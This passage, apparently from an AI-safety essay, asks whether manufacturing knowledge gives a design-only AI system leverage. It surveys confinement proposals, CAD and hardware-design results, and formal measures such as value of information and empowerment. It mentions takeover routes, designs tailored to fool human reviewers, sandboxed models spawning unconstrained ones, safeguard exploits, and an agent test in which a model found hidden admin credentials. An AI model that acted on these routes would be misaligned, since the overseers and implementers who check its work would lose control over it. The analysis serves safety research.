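# Whether design-for-manufacture knowledge gives a design-only AI system leverage over the world

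## AI systems that only design, and the people who build what they design

Design for manufacture is the engineering practice of shaping a product so that existing factories can make it reliably and at reasonable cost. AI systems now do some of this work. Suppose an engineer asks one for a small water pump and gets back a finished drawing, with dimensions, materials and a list of bolts and seals. Nothing has changed yet outside the computer. People still have to check the drawing, decide whether the pump is worth the money, cast and machine the housing, assemble the parts and switch the pump on, and any of them can refuse.

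A design-only AI system produces only designs (drawings, models, specifications) and cannot buy, build, send messages or run machines. Its implementers are the people and firms who review, pay for, make, assemble and test what it designs. To be useful to them, the system needs design-for-manufacture knowledge, which is knowledge of what particular production processes, materials and standard parts allow. The question is whether that knowledge gives the system, or someone using it, power to change the world that they would otherwise lack.

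The worry takes two forms. Takeover risk is the risk that an AI system pursuing its own aims gains control that humans cannot take back. Misuse risk is the risk that a person uses an AI system to cause serious harm, as when the customer wants the pump for a weapons plant and had lacked a workable drawing. AI safety researchers often speak of "loss of control", which is broader than takeover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the term to include the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems and a gradual drift of economic and political influence towards AI. It lists abilities that would help undermine human control, including planning, persuasion, evading oversight, getting money and computing power, and cyberattack. The list does not include knowledge of manufacturing, and very little published work directly examines that knowledge as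 a source of risk.

### Drexler's engineering department

The idea of confining a powerful AI system to technical subjects is older than today's language models. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2015) deliberately assumed a hard case in which AI systems can rapidly improve AI systems, nobody can read their inner workings, nobody knows how to control a superintelligent agent, and people will use the technology anyway because it is so profitable. He asked which uses would still carry low risk. In his account, the danger comes from developing a system that acquires broad knowledge of the world, forms long-range goals and plans on a global scale. It is safer to develop a tool that works on a given problem with the resources its users assign and delivers an answer.

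Drexler proposed separating the ability to learn from the knowledge learned. An AI system that can rewrite other AI systems would be told to produce the smallest system that can still learn whatever a teacher gives it. Size here means minimum description length (MDL), a measure of how compactly something can be described. Because facts take up room, the smallest learner would leave out most of them, particularly contingent facts, which could have been otherwise and which reasoning alone cannot supply. His main example is vocabulary, since nobody can work out a Chinese dictionary without having encountered Chinese. What remains should fall roughly within mathematics, logic and the other formal sciences. Drexler expected specific plans for acting on the outside world to drop out too, because they also need many contingent facts.

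People would then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner one speciality, using a curriculum they had audited. He called this control of inputs "knowledge metering". A second round of distillation after the teaching could remove whatever the job did not require, including the ability to keep learning. Restarting every task from the same saved state would keep a specialist from accumulating information across tasks. One of his examples is a specialist in the joint structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems of hypersonic aircraft. He thought that keeping language, politics and geophysics out of its education might take some care but need not always be difficult.

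A specialist solves only part of a problem, so an appendix to the report combines several specialists into something like an engineering department. For the pump, this arrangement works as follows.

1. The user describes the pump to a "chat-and-sketch-bot", a specialist in the language and diagrams of one engineering field. The bot produces annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria, such as flow and pressure.
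2. A specification generator turns these into a formal, essentially physical description of the task. An explainer translates in the other direction, so that the user hears about requirements that are ambiguous, inconsistent or impossible to meet.
3. Design generators propose candidate pumps, and can draw on a catalogue of earlier solutions.
4. Evaluators score each candidate against physical constraints and the performance criteria, with help from a separate simulation server.
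5. Generation and evaluation repeat as often as necessary, after which the interface presents the design to the user and explains it.
6. A curator stores designs that are novel and good enough in the catalogue, which acts as the department's memory.

The interface in the first two steps is the only component that deals with the customer. It cannot design a pump and contributes nothing to the engineering. The catalogue lets the whole system improve with experience, but it accumulates only pump designs, not observations about the people who order them.

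Drexler saw good reason to think that engineering systems on this plan could work at a superintelligent level without a substantial risk from strong agency. But he also warned that safe components can add up to an unsafe whole. He saw a subtler difficulty in means-ends analysis, which compares the present state with a goal and chooses steps to close the gap. He wrote that its forms lie on a continuum that "embraces both circuit design and strategic planning". Searching for an arrangement of pipes that delivers water may use much the same methods as searching for an arrangement of events that delivers influence. If so, the main things keeping a pump-design system from strategic planning are its limited knowledge of the world and the narrow form its answers may take. This conclusion goes a step beyond Drexler's text, but it fits the effort he put into metering.

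### Keeping people out of the picture

Other proposals limited how AI systems could model human minds. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI system whose makers have prevented it from modelling minds in more detail than a list of approved models allows. ("Genie" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI that carries out limited tasks for a user, and "behaviorist" alludes to the psychologists who declined to discuss mental life.) Such a system might still achieve something very important because it might understand material objects and technology extremely well. But it would be poorly equipped to manipulate its programmers, and it would not simulate people in enough detail to make the simulations sentient.

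The entry sketches two ways to build such a system. The system could detect when a problem is turning into one about minds, and switch to an approved model. Or its makers could use known algorithms, rule out self-improvement, and have human monitors approve each new subject before the system takes it up. That approval process would become unmanageable if a new subject arose every second. Either way, most of the work of making an AI system controllable would remain. The makers would also need a reliable test for when the system is modelling a human, "including modeling something else that was partially affected by humans", which covers a great deal of engineering.

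In a comment under the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano called the idea too improbable to deserve attention while more urgent problems remained. He doubted that people would accept so large a loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the restriction made the problem much easier. If a system behaves well only until it starts thinking about people, he argued, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably show up some other way. The first objection is weaker against a tool that customers want only for engineering, since they never asked it to understand people, but the second applies fully even to a system that designs pumps.

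Of the arguments for building AI systems without models of people, the one in *Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) bears most directly on implementers. In its example, an advanced AI system designs a city's mass transit, and the city must decide whether to build designs that look sensible and come with supporting arguments. If the system models human judgement, its design may partly fit what reviewers approve of and only partly what makes good transit. A design that looks good is then weaker evidence of a good design than it would be from a system without such a model. Likewise, an engineer's check of the pump drawing is more informative when the system cannot anticipate what she will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that some bias remains even without such a model, because developers discard the versions whose faults they catch and keep those whose faults they miss,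 but they judged this pressure weaker than the pressure inside a system that models its reviewers.

A year later, Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, named the technical version of the idea STEM AI. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to confirm that it was not reasoning about anything outside those problems. The hope was again that the system would be much less able to trick people.

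Hubinger acknowledged several weaknesses. He thought the best possible STEM AIs would likely be malign, because aims that are useful for almost any goal would bring them into conflict with humans. Safety therefore depended on keeping such optimisation from arising in practice. A model that considered only things inside the sandbox could still create other models that considered things outside it. STEM AI would also be useless for research on aligning AI with people, because it would have learned nothing about them, and the technology it produced could make it easier for others to build dangerous systems. He still thought that solving purely technical problems, including nanotechnology, could bring enormous economic gains and even a decisive strategic advantage. Whoever held the system would have that advantage, so STEM AI protects less well against misuse than against AI takeover.

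### General models with restricted outputs

The leading AI companies train their models in nearly the opposite way. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), including the web archive Common Crawl and material that crawlers collected between about March 2013 and May 2026. The most relevant sources include patent and technical repositories, legal and government sites, and community sites. In its description of Claude Opus 5's training data, Anthropic (2026) states that its crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. Models like these are therefore trained on text about purchasing departments, customs rules and confidence tricks as well as pumps.

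Research on automatic drafting has also shifted toward general-purpose language models. *CADSmith* (2026) describes how early programs such as DeepCAD learned directly from sequences of commands in computer-aided design (CAD) software, whereas later ones adapt an existing language model. One of the later programs, Text-to-CadQuery, adapted its model using 170,000 pairs of descriptions and code. In *TOOLCAD*, Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026) taught open-source language models to operate CAD software using reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored attempts. Their models performed comparably to proprietary ones.

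A design-only system today is therefore usually a general model with limits on what it may output. Companies already sell general models with limits of a different kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 presents them as two configurations of one model, with extra safeguards on Fable that block certain tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Such safeguards leave the model's underlying knowledge in place, and users sometimes get around them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* mentions a 2025 study that collected over 60,000 successful exploits against 19 commercial models.

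A design-only limit can be firmer than a trained refusal because the software around the model can enforce it, by accepting only a drawing file and denying the model any network connection. Drexler also wanted fixed interfaces of this kind, and they work regardless of what the model has read. But a general model lacks his other protection, the assurance that the designer knows too little about the world to plan in it. The drawing still reaches people, and a model that understands reviewers could in principle tailor it to them.

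Narrow training remains possible on a small scale. In *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026) built Mini-Enedina, a language model of 37.5 million parameters that learned only Timoshenko beam analysis, a standard theory of how beams bend and shear. They trained it on data from physics simulations instead of the web and deliberately left it incompetent at everything else. All its outputs had valid structure. Mini-Enedina comes close to one of Drexler's specialists, but it isn't superintelligent. It also covers only one type of calculation, while designing even a modest pump takes dozens, along with choices that no beam equation settles.

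Filtering the training data of a larger model is a middle option. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls this an effective way to limit dual-use knowledge, such as how to mount biological or cyber attacks, but notes that the experiments are expensive and error-prone and that web-scale collections are hard to curate. Manufacturing knowledge would probably be harder to filter out than either of those subjects, because it turns up in repair manuals, parts catalogues and hobby forums. A design system would also be much less useful without it.

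### Why manufacturing knowledge is the awkward case

All these proposals assume that technical knowledge can be separated from knowledge of the human world. That is true for much of the pump. For example, the pressure that a steel housing will bear depends on its shape and on measurable properties of steel. But the diameters in which suppliers stock bolts can't be derived from physics, because people agreed on them. An assembly sequence that leaves room for a hand and a spanner even contains information about human bodies.

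Much design-for-manufacture knowledge is contingent by Drexler's own test, and like vocabulary, somebody has to teach it. The outline of academic disciplines he reproduced groups engineering with the professions, alongside business, law and military science, rather than with the formal sciences he expected a distilled learner to keep. He also warned that tasks in some fields carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the world. Kumar and Garrabrant made a similar point about transit systems, which are hard even to specify without mentioning the humans who will ride in them.

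How much leverage a design-only system gains from manufacturing knowledge depends on how much it could infer from that knowledge. A table of bolt sizes shows that bolts are standardised, but would give the system almost no help in persuading a purchasing manager. A large collection of process notes, supplier limits and assembly instructions would show far more about how industry works. Drexler thought it could be extremely hard to judge how much a system could infer from informal knowledge of the world.

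Leaving out design-for-manufacture knowledge also has a cost. Drexler's list of what an engineering system should do includes simulating designs and evaluating their performance, but not checking that a factory can make them. Without that check, the implementers would have to spend money reworking the pump to suit their machines, and they would go over the whole design again as they did so.

A designer who wanted to keep to the spirit of metering could supply only the bare limits, such as a minimum wall thickness and a list of permitted bolts, without explaining where they came from. The evaluators could reject any pump that broke them. Drexler listed the choice between teaching a system and loading a database as a topic needing study, and manufacturing limits look well suited to the database. A general model has already learned many of these limits in training, along with the human background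 that metering was meant to withhold, so the choice hardly arises.

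## What design-for-manufacture knowledge contains, and how well AI systems have it

Design-for-manufacture knowledge includes textbook rules that hold in almost any factory and unpublished facts about a particular supplier's machines. The textbook rules cover process limits, tolerances, standard sizes, material behaviour and assembly order. AI systems now handle much of this textbook knowledge, but they apply it unevenly.

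### What a designer has to know

Every manufacturing process restricts the shapes it can produce. In fused deposition modelling, a common 3D printing method, a nozzle lays down molten plastic in layers, each of which has to rest on the one below. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual rule that a downward-facing surface leaning more than about 45 degrees from the vertical is hard to print reliably. The designer then has to turn the part, change its shape or add temporary supports that someone must later remove. In milling, the cutter is round, so it cannot leave a perfectly sharp inside corner, and in moulding, a part needs slightly tapered walls or it will stick in the mould.

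For a benchmark of AI-generated designs, Dong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MUSE*, put together reference tables of such limits, including these:

| Process | Main restrictions | Typical precision |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-controlled milling | The cutter must reach every surface, and the design must allow for its radius | ±0.05–0.10 mm |
| Laser cutting | Flat shapes only, in sheets thinner than 5 mm | ±0.05–0.20 mm |
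| 3D printing | The part must fit in a space of 300 × 300 × 300 mm; strength varies with direction | ±0.10–0.50 mm |
| Injection moulding | Needs a mould and tapered walls, and the part must come out of the mould | ±0.01–0.05 mm |
| Silicone casting | Needs a master model; risks shrinkage and bubbles | ±0.1–0.3 mm |

These figures suit a modest workshop. Industrial lasers cut much thicker steel and some printers build much larger parts, so the right limits depend on whose machine will make the part.

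The last column matters most where two parts meet. A tolerance is the error that a drawing permits in a dimension. Suppose the shaft of the water pump is nominally 10 mm across and the hole it turns in is 10.1 mm. If a 3D printer makes both to within 0.1 mm, the gap between them can be anything from minus 0.1 mm to 0.3 mm, so some shafts will not go in. Milling both to within 0.05 mm keeps the gap between 0 and 0.2 mm. But precision costs money, and course notes from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) advise designers to use the widest tolerances possible. The notes add that errors accumulate when parts are stacked, which is one reason products with fewer parts tend to fit together better.

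Standard parts save work because nobody has to design or make them, but they also fix the dimensions of whatever surrounds them. A designer who picks a 6 mm bolt for the pump also sets the size of the hole and the room needed for a spanner.

Materials, joints and processes also limit one another. A snap-fit, such as the springy hook that closes a battery cover, has to bend, but acrylic is rigid and brittle. Dong and colleagues record those two facts in separate tables, so a designer has to combine them to see that an acrylic snap-fit will probably crack. A printed part is usually weakest between its layers, so turning it to avoid an overhang can leave it weak in the direction of the load.

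Finally, it must be possible to assemble the product. The pump's impeller, the wheel that pushes the water, must go in before the cover goes on, and nothing can block its path at that point. Dong and colleagues left assembly order out of their benchmark because checking it requires reasoning about how parts move, whether they collide and what the half-built product looks like. Prices and delivery times also influence designs, but they are facts about particular firms and can change from week to week.

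Rules of thumb can mislead even when they sound sensible. One guideline for sheet metal is to avoid complicated bent parts, because they waste material, and to join simpler pieces instead. Boothroyd Dewhurst, a company that sells software for this kind of analysis, estimated the cost of both versions for a run of 100,000. The single bent part came to $0.678, and the joined version that the guideline recommends came to $1.050, about 55% more. Splitting the part saved about one cent of metal but added 20 cents of assembly, along with extra processing and tooling.

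### Putting a number on assembly

The company is named after Geoffrey Boothroyd and Peter Dewhurst, who developed a way to estimate such costs before a product exists. Dewhurst and Meeker's *DFMA* traces the background to the 1970s, when manufacturers found that a robot could not place parts properly without extra feeders and grippers to present them.

The first step of the method is to decide which parts need to be separate. A part counts as essential if it moves relative to the others, if it has to be a different material, or if people could not otherwise assemble the product or take it apart. In the pump, the impeller meets the first condition because it turns inside the housing. The rubber seal meets the second, and the cover meets the third because the impeller could not go into the housing without a removable cover. The bolts that hold the cover on meet none of the conditions, so the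 designer should look for a way to eliminate them, perhaps by giving the cover its own screw thread.

The assembly index, also called assembly efficiency, compares an ideal assembly time with the real one:

E = (N × t₀) / t

N is the number of essential parts, t₀ is the time needed to assemble an ideal part, usually 3 seconds, and t is the total assembly time. To estimate t, engineers use published charts to find how long each part takes to pick up and position, and how long it takes to insert or fasten, then add these times together. PALNI's open textbook chapter *Example DFMA Analysis Using DFA Index* recommends using actual times wherever possible, but early in design there is often nothing to time.

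*Hand-Calculated Savings* (Range, 2013) describes how the consultancy Acorn Product Development used the index on a device with many small moving optical parts for focusing lasers. The client had one working prototype, with 374 parts, and wanted to make several hundred a month. The charts gave an assembly time of 0.925 hours, or 3,330 seconds, and an index of 16.6%. These figures imply about 184 essential parts, because 184 × 3 seconds is 552 seconds, which is 16.6% of 3,330.

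Acorn replaced two aluminium mounting bars with one plastic structure, swapped screws and retaining rings for features that let parts drop or snap into place, and removed an idler gear from the drive. More than 80 parts then needed only one operation each to position and secure. The new design had 148 parts and a predicted assembly time of 0.43 hours, or 1,548 seconds. Its index was 20.7%, which implies about 107 essential parts (107 × 3 seconds = 321 seconds, or 20.7% of 1,548).

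Assembly time fell by more than half, but the index rose by only about four percentage points, probably because the redesign removed some parts that counted as essential under the method, such as the gear, so the ideal assembly time fell along with the actual time. If the number of essential parts had stayed at 184, the index would have reached about 36%. The index understates the practical gains. The first redesigned prototype took 30 minutes to assemble, close to the predicted 26, and Range put the total saving at around half a million dollars a year.

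An AI system can do this arithmetic easily. Judging whether a part will be awkward to handle is harder, and people disagree about that too. In Summers and Mocko (2012), a class of mechanical engineering students used the method on the same clicker pen and estimated assembly times ranging from 23.64 to 44.89 seconds. Range found that errors of 20% were common for single operations in another product with over 1,700 parts, and that a few reached about 200%. But the errors largely cancelled out, so the estimate for the whole product was within 2% of the measured time. The method is therefore better for comparing whole designs than for judging a single detail, such as one screw.

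A high index also does not guarantee a good product. In MIT lecture slides, Whitney (2004) showed improvements that raised a staple gun's index from 17% to 25%, or to 30% at some risk to its performance. He then showed a low-cost staple gun that scored 31% and asked whether it was better.

A system that supplies this knowledge during design can also save far more than one that supplies it after production has begun. In an example in *Design for Assembly*, manual assembly accounts for 98 cents of a product's total cost of $2.22. If the product is already in production, a redesign just to reduce that figure would almost certainly not pay, because the manufacturer would have to invest in new tooling.

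### Written rules and rocket engines

Software can hold manufacturing knowledge in several forms, including code written by engineers. Engineers at LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, have programmed its Noyron system with physics, design logic and the limits of metal 3D printing. Given a specification for a rocket engine, such as its thrust and propellants, Noyron generates the complete geometry without anyone drawing it.

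LEAP 71 hot-fired a Noyron engine in June 2024, running it on a test stand where it burned kerosene with liquid oxygen. The engine produced about 5 kilonewtons of thrust, roughly enough to lift half a tonne. The German company AMCM printed it in a copper alloy, the University of Sheffield did the finishing work, and Airborne Engineering tested it at Westcott in England.

In December 2024 the company fired a second type of engine, an aerospike of similar thrust. In an aerospike, the exhaust flows around a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle. This time Aconity3D printed the engine and Solukon removed the loose metal powder left inside. The Fraunhofer Institute for Laser Technology heat-treated it, a University of Sheffield team prepared it for the test, and Airborne Engineering ran the test. Noyron produced a shape that all these organisations could work with, but they did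 all the work that followed.

An engineer can read and correct written rules, but somebody has to write each one, so Noyron's skill extends only to the kinds of product its engineers have programmed. It has extensive rules for cooling a combustion chamber, but these would not help it design a battery cover.

### A language model with checking tools

AgentsCAD, a system by George and colleagues, combines a learned classifier with a language model and keeps some written rules. It finds surfaces on an existing part that would be hard to print and changes the part's shape to suit the printer.

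They first hoped that a language model could work from raw measurements of each surface. It could not do so reliably, because long lists of numbers gave no hint of what a surface was for or which surfaces touched. A flat face that borders a cylinder may be the rim of a hole, for example, but the area and angle of the face alone do not reveal that. AgentsCAD therefore prepares a fuller description before the language model begins:

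1. Software reads the part from a standard design file and records the type, area, position and tilt of every surface.
2. A fixed rule compares each surface with the build direction and flags possible overhangs. No language model is involved, so none can overlook or invent a result at this stage.
3. The system renders the part so that a person can inspect it, and then lists which surfaces share an edge.
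4. A neural network labels each surface as belonging to one of 25 kinds of feature, such as a pocket or a chamfer (a sloped edge).
5. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, receives all this along with notes on similar past cases. It must first consider turning the part, then small changes of shape, then temporary supports and, as a last resort, splitting the part.
6. A script tests up to four ways of turning the part and chooses the best.
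7. Another program makes the recommended changes to the geometry.
8. A second model, GPT-4o, looks at pictures from four angles and answers yes-or-no questions about whether each change worked.
9. The system writes out the new design file, a report for the engineer and a record of every stage.

The network in step 4 is the learned classifier. The team trained it on 59,665 example parts, and the best version labelled 85.0% of surfaces correctly in testing, compared with 53.8% for an older type of network with the same inputs. Most of the best version's mistakes were at the boundaries between features, where a surface has neighbours of more than one kind. A classifier like this can recognise features such as slots but cannot decide what to do about them.

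The main demonstration used a simple birdhouse with two round holes whose roofs were unsupported because the holes ran horizontally. Turning the birdhouse by 90 degrees fixed one hole by making it vertical. The system gave the other a teardrop shape, whose pointed top a printer can build without support. The changes removed only 0.75% of the material, and a final check found no overhangs left to fix. The language model did not do this alone, since a built-in rule overrode its choice of which face to lay on the printer bed, and the system rejected two unnecessary chamfers.

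The most informative result came from removing the language model's two tools. One calculated the exact rotation needed to lay a given face flat, and the other listed the overhangs after a rotation. Without them, the model consistently made up angles. In one case it proposed rotating a part by +45 degrees when the correct answer was −30, then confidently stated that no overhangs remained. With both tools, it made none of these errors in any test case. So the model had the rule about overhangs, but without the tools it could not reliably tell whether a particular shape met it.

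AgentsCAD handles only single parts and has been tested only a few times. George and colleagues also describe a related system, RocketSmith, that helps people design and manufacture high-powered model rockets. Users flew four of the rockets it generated and recovered two in a condition to fly again.

### How frontier models score on assemblies

Products with several parts are a harder test, and MUSE contains 106 of them, mostly furniture and small household objects. For each product, the AI model receives a written specification and a diagram showing which components connect and how, then writes a program that generates the object's 3D geometry. Automated checks test whether the program runs, whether the solids are closed and don't overlap, and whether the right components meet in the right kind of joint. A vision-language model then judges from drawings of the object whether it would do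 its job and stay standing.

| Model | Program runs | Valid geometry | Joint-type score | Passes every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.1% | 89.6% | 74.2% | 57.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.4% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 34.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.4% | 58.5% | 33.0% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.1% | 56.6% | 41.2% | 22.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.8% | 13.2% | 1.4% | 1.9% |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, passed every check on 2 of the designs, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 61. Each model had one attempt at each design. Unlike the others, Astra ran through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which may account for some of its lead.

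The remaining errors are the kind that cause trouble in a workshop. In joints where the software could measure the gap, Astra's gaps differed from the reference design by an average of 0.33 mm, several times the error that Dong and colleagues allow for milling. Some of those joints might still work, since each specification permits a range of gaps. GPT-5.5 usually made holes of the right diameter but made some too shallow, which would cause a screw to bottom out.

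The 57.5% is not a build rate, which is the share of a system's designs that people make as specified, without redesigning them. Nobody manufactured the reference designs, and the drawings alone cannot show whether a chair will bear a person's weight. The tasks also state the manufacturing method, the permitted dimensions and the required gaps, which an engineer asking for a pump would seldom specify in full. MUSE therefore measures how well a model applies limits it is given more than whether it already knows them.

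### Devices that people have built

OpenAI's *Accelerating engineering for the physical world*, published on 3 November 2026, describes a more realistic test of its model GPT-6 Astra, which aimed to create a device without any person directly editing the design. Two members of the hardware team worked on it as a side project, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026). The result was a gadget for talking to Codex. GPT-6 Astra worked out what the device should do, styled it, and designed the case and the internal structure that holds the components. It also selected the electronic parts, laid out the circuit board to fit inside the case and wrote the software.

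The design took less than a week, and a contract manufacturer delivered a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. But the device would still need several rounds of review and revision before it was ready for production. Astra had not consistently accounted for the manufacturer's capabilities, tolerances, or details needed for assembly.

The model may have failed because it didn't know what this particular manufacturer could do. If so, a list of the factory's limits would help. Or it may have known the limits but lost track of them while fitting a board into a case. It would then have needed something to check its work, as the language model in AgentsCAD did. OpenAI's description fits either explanation, and both may be true.

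Models are improving quickly on the parts of the job that benchmarks measure. BenchCAD 2.0 tests whether a model can reconstruct three-dimensional parts and assemblies and identify the connections on a circuit board. Astra scored 0.594 on it at its highest reasoning setting, and a newer internal OpenAI model scored 0.875. Reconstructing a part is easier to score than judging whether a particular factory can make it, so models may have improved less at judging manufacturability.

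Anthropic published *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) six days after OpenAI's post. It had asked Claude to design a speakerphone, a hub for a voice assistant and a handheld virtual pet, and all three prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuits. A little over a year earlier, the Claude models it tested could not reliably lay out a circuit board.

EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 produced specifications, circuit diagrams, board layouts, software and a parts list from a short request. Diode Computers, a company that designs and makes circuit boards, then assembled the devices under the model's direction. While designing the speakerphone, the model moved some signals to different pins on a chip to relieve crowding among the copper tracks. On an internal test of placing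 components and routing the connections between them, Fable 5.2 scored 69%, compared with 25% for Fable 5.

These results are consistent with OpenAI's. Anthropic reported that prototypes worked, while OpenAI's reservations were about readiness for production, a higher standard. EconoTimes points out that the three builds do not show whether the devices would last or meet commercial certification standards. Three devices are also too few to give a useful build rate.

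Circuit boards may suit AI systems particularly well, because board manufacturers publish the narrowest tracks and smallest gaps they can produce, and ordinary design software automatically checks a layout against those limits. Computer chips have even stricter rules and more elaborate checks, and OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had optimised circuits used in Jalapeño, its first custom chip for running AI models. Mechanical parts have no single check that covers as much, and people often can't tell whether a case is awkward to assemble until someone tries.

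An amateur's project from late November 2026 shows how much a model can do with the published knowledge. In *Eurorack wavetable polysynth designed by Claude Fable 5.2*, Svensson (2026) asked the model for a music synthesizer module that a circuit-board manufacturer could make. The model designed it, including the software, in about thirty minutes, whereas Svensson had needed several evenings for simpler boards. The project cost about $200, and the module worked when first switched on, although a ready-made processor board handled most of the difficult functions.

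Two shortcomings involved physical contact. The control knobs were so crowded that Svensson called the ergonomics terrible and joked that Claude has no fingers. Svensson also measured the components when they arrived, because their documentation left out some dimensions that the layout depended on. The measurements led to a small revision of the board before it went to the manufacturer. When documentation omits a dimension like this, a design-only system has to rely on someone who has the part to measure it.

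## When knowledge gives its holder leverage

Svensson's measurements of the synthesizer's components were useful because they led to a change in the board. If every part had fitted the first layout, the finished board would have been the same without the measurements. Svensson could not know in advance whether the parts would fit, so any estimate of the value of measuring has to average over both cases.

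Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, calls this average the value of information. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, credit the first definition to Ronald Howard, in 1966. It is the best expected result for someone who learns a fact before choosing, minus the best expected result for someone who chooses without it. For a fact X, a choice d and a result U:

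VoI(X) = E[ max over d of E(U | d, X) ] − max over d of E(U | d)

E is the average over whatever is uncertain. The choice can vary with X only in the first term. If the same choice is best for every value of X, the two terms are equal and the information has no value.

Suppose the designer of a water pump thinks it equally likely that a foundry can cast walls as thin as 3 mm or only 5 mm. A thin-walled pump is worth 100 if the foundry can cast it and nothing otherwise. A thick-walled pump is worth 60 either way. Without knowing the foundry's limit, the designer chooses thick walls and gets 60, because the thin design is worth only 50 on average. If the designer learns the limit before choosing, the result is 100 half the time and 60 the other half, or 80 on average. Knowing the limit is therefore worth 20. It would be worth nothing if the customer had already insisted on thick walls.

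Howard's formula assumes that whoever holds the information can find the best choice. The same knowledge can therefore be worth less to a weaker designer, such as AgentsCAD's language model without its tools.

Leverage also depends on which choices the holder of the knowledge can make. Howard's example was a construction company working out how much it should pay to learn the lowest rival bid for a contract. A design-only system that learned that bid could hardly profit from it, because it does not submit bids.

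Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, asked when one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision. Using a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called one experiment more informative than a second if, for every set of actions, every expected loss attainable with the second is also attainable with the first. He proved that the first is more informative if adding random noise to its results can reproduce the second's. For example, a clean copy of the foundry's limits is more informative than a smudged one, because anyone with the clean copy could produce the smudged one from it. Blackwell proved the converse only for choices between two hypotheses. Sherman and Stein later proved it for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed that restriction.

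Many pairs of sources have no such ranking. For example, neither a table of casting limits nor a list of the foundry's customers can be produced by degrading the other. Which is more useful depends on whether the holder is choosing a wall thickness or looking for a buyer. We can't say how much power a body of knowledge gives without specifying the actions its holder can take.

### What an agent can affect

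Everitt and colleagues contrast the value of information with the value of control, which is positive when a decision-maker would benefit from setting a variable. In the pump example, a designer who could ensure that the foundry could cast 3 mm walls would always get 100. That control is worth 40, twice as much as knowing the limit. But a positive value of control does not mean that the agent can set the variable, and the designer may have no way to improve the foundry.

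In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, proposed a measure of the control that an agent actually has. They treated the world as a communication channel. The agent sends signals into it by acting and receives them later through its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

Empowerment = max over p(A) of I(A; S)

A is a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent senses after the last of them. I is mutual information, the average number of bits that S reveals about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. Two actions with reliably different results give one bit, and four give two bits. An agent with no control over what it senses has zero bits.

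In one experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on a grid could sense only the rough direction of a signal. Its sensor had 16 states, which limited its empowerment to 4 bits. Near the source, an agent with well-chosen moves reached that limit in four steps. From the starting points 20 cells away, it could not get to the far side of the source in time, and its empowerment fell to 2.807 bits, equivalent to seven distinguishable outcomes. When the researchers allowed longer jumps, the agent reached 4 bits from every starting point they tried, although it had learned nothing new.

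Knowledge can raise empowerment too. Klyubin and colleagues cite a result from information theory that knowing the state of a channel may increase its capacity. For example, suppose a lever opens a valve in one position and closes it in the other, but someone rewires it at random every morning. An agent that knows the wiring has one bit of control, while an agent that doesn't has zero, because the valve is as likely to open as to close whatever it does. If the lever is disconnected, both have zero. Design-for-manufacture knowledge works similarly, by making the result of a drawing more predictable, and it has no effect if nobody builds from the drawings.

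Klyubin and colleagues count only the influence that an agent can perceive. By their measure, a design-only system that never learned what happened to its pumps would have zero empowerment, even if a thousand villages used them to draw water. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) avoids this problem by defining empowerment over the state of the environment. It also measures the influence an agent has when it acts as it normally does, rather than the most influence it could have.

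They tested whether their measure of empowerment could detect an agent gaining access. Language models had to find a username and password on a hidden page of a shopping site, then use them to log in as an administrator. GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts when it could remember its previous step. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True empowerment cannot be negative, but the estimate can.) Knowing the password was useful here because the model could type it into a login page that granted new permissions. A design-only system would have nowhere to enter it.

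### Defining leverage

Leverage is the increase in what an agent can bring about, given its output channel, that a piece of knowledge or an added permission makes possible. The output channel is the route by which its outputs can affect anything outside it. This definition adapts Howard's subtraction, and makes the channel explicit. Let V(G, K, C) be the best expected result for an aim G that an agent with knowledge K can achieve through a channel C. Then:

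Leverage of extra knowledge k = V(G, K + k, C) − V(G, K, C)

Leverage of an extra permission c = V(G, K, C + c) − V(G, K, C)

The same knowledge can give a system and its user very different amounts of leverage. The user can pay a foundry, and so can act through money and machines, while the system can act only through drawings. Their aims may also differ, which matters because leverage can only be measured relative to a specified aim.

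A toy example with invented figures shows how much this matters. A system produces 100 pump designs a year, and implementers discard any they cannot make as drawn. Design-for-manufacture knowledge raises the build rate from 30% to 90%. The expected effect on an aim is

effect = N × b × v

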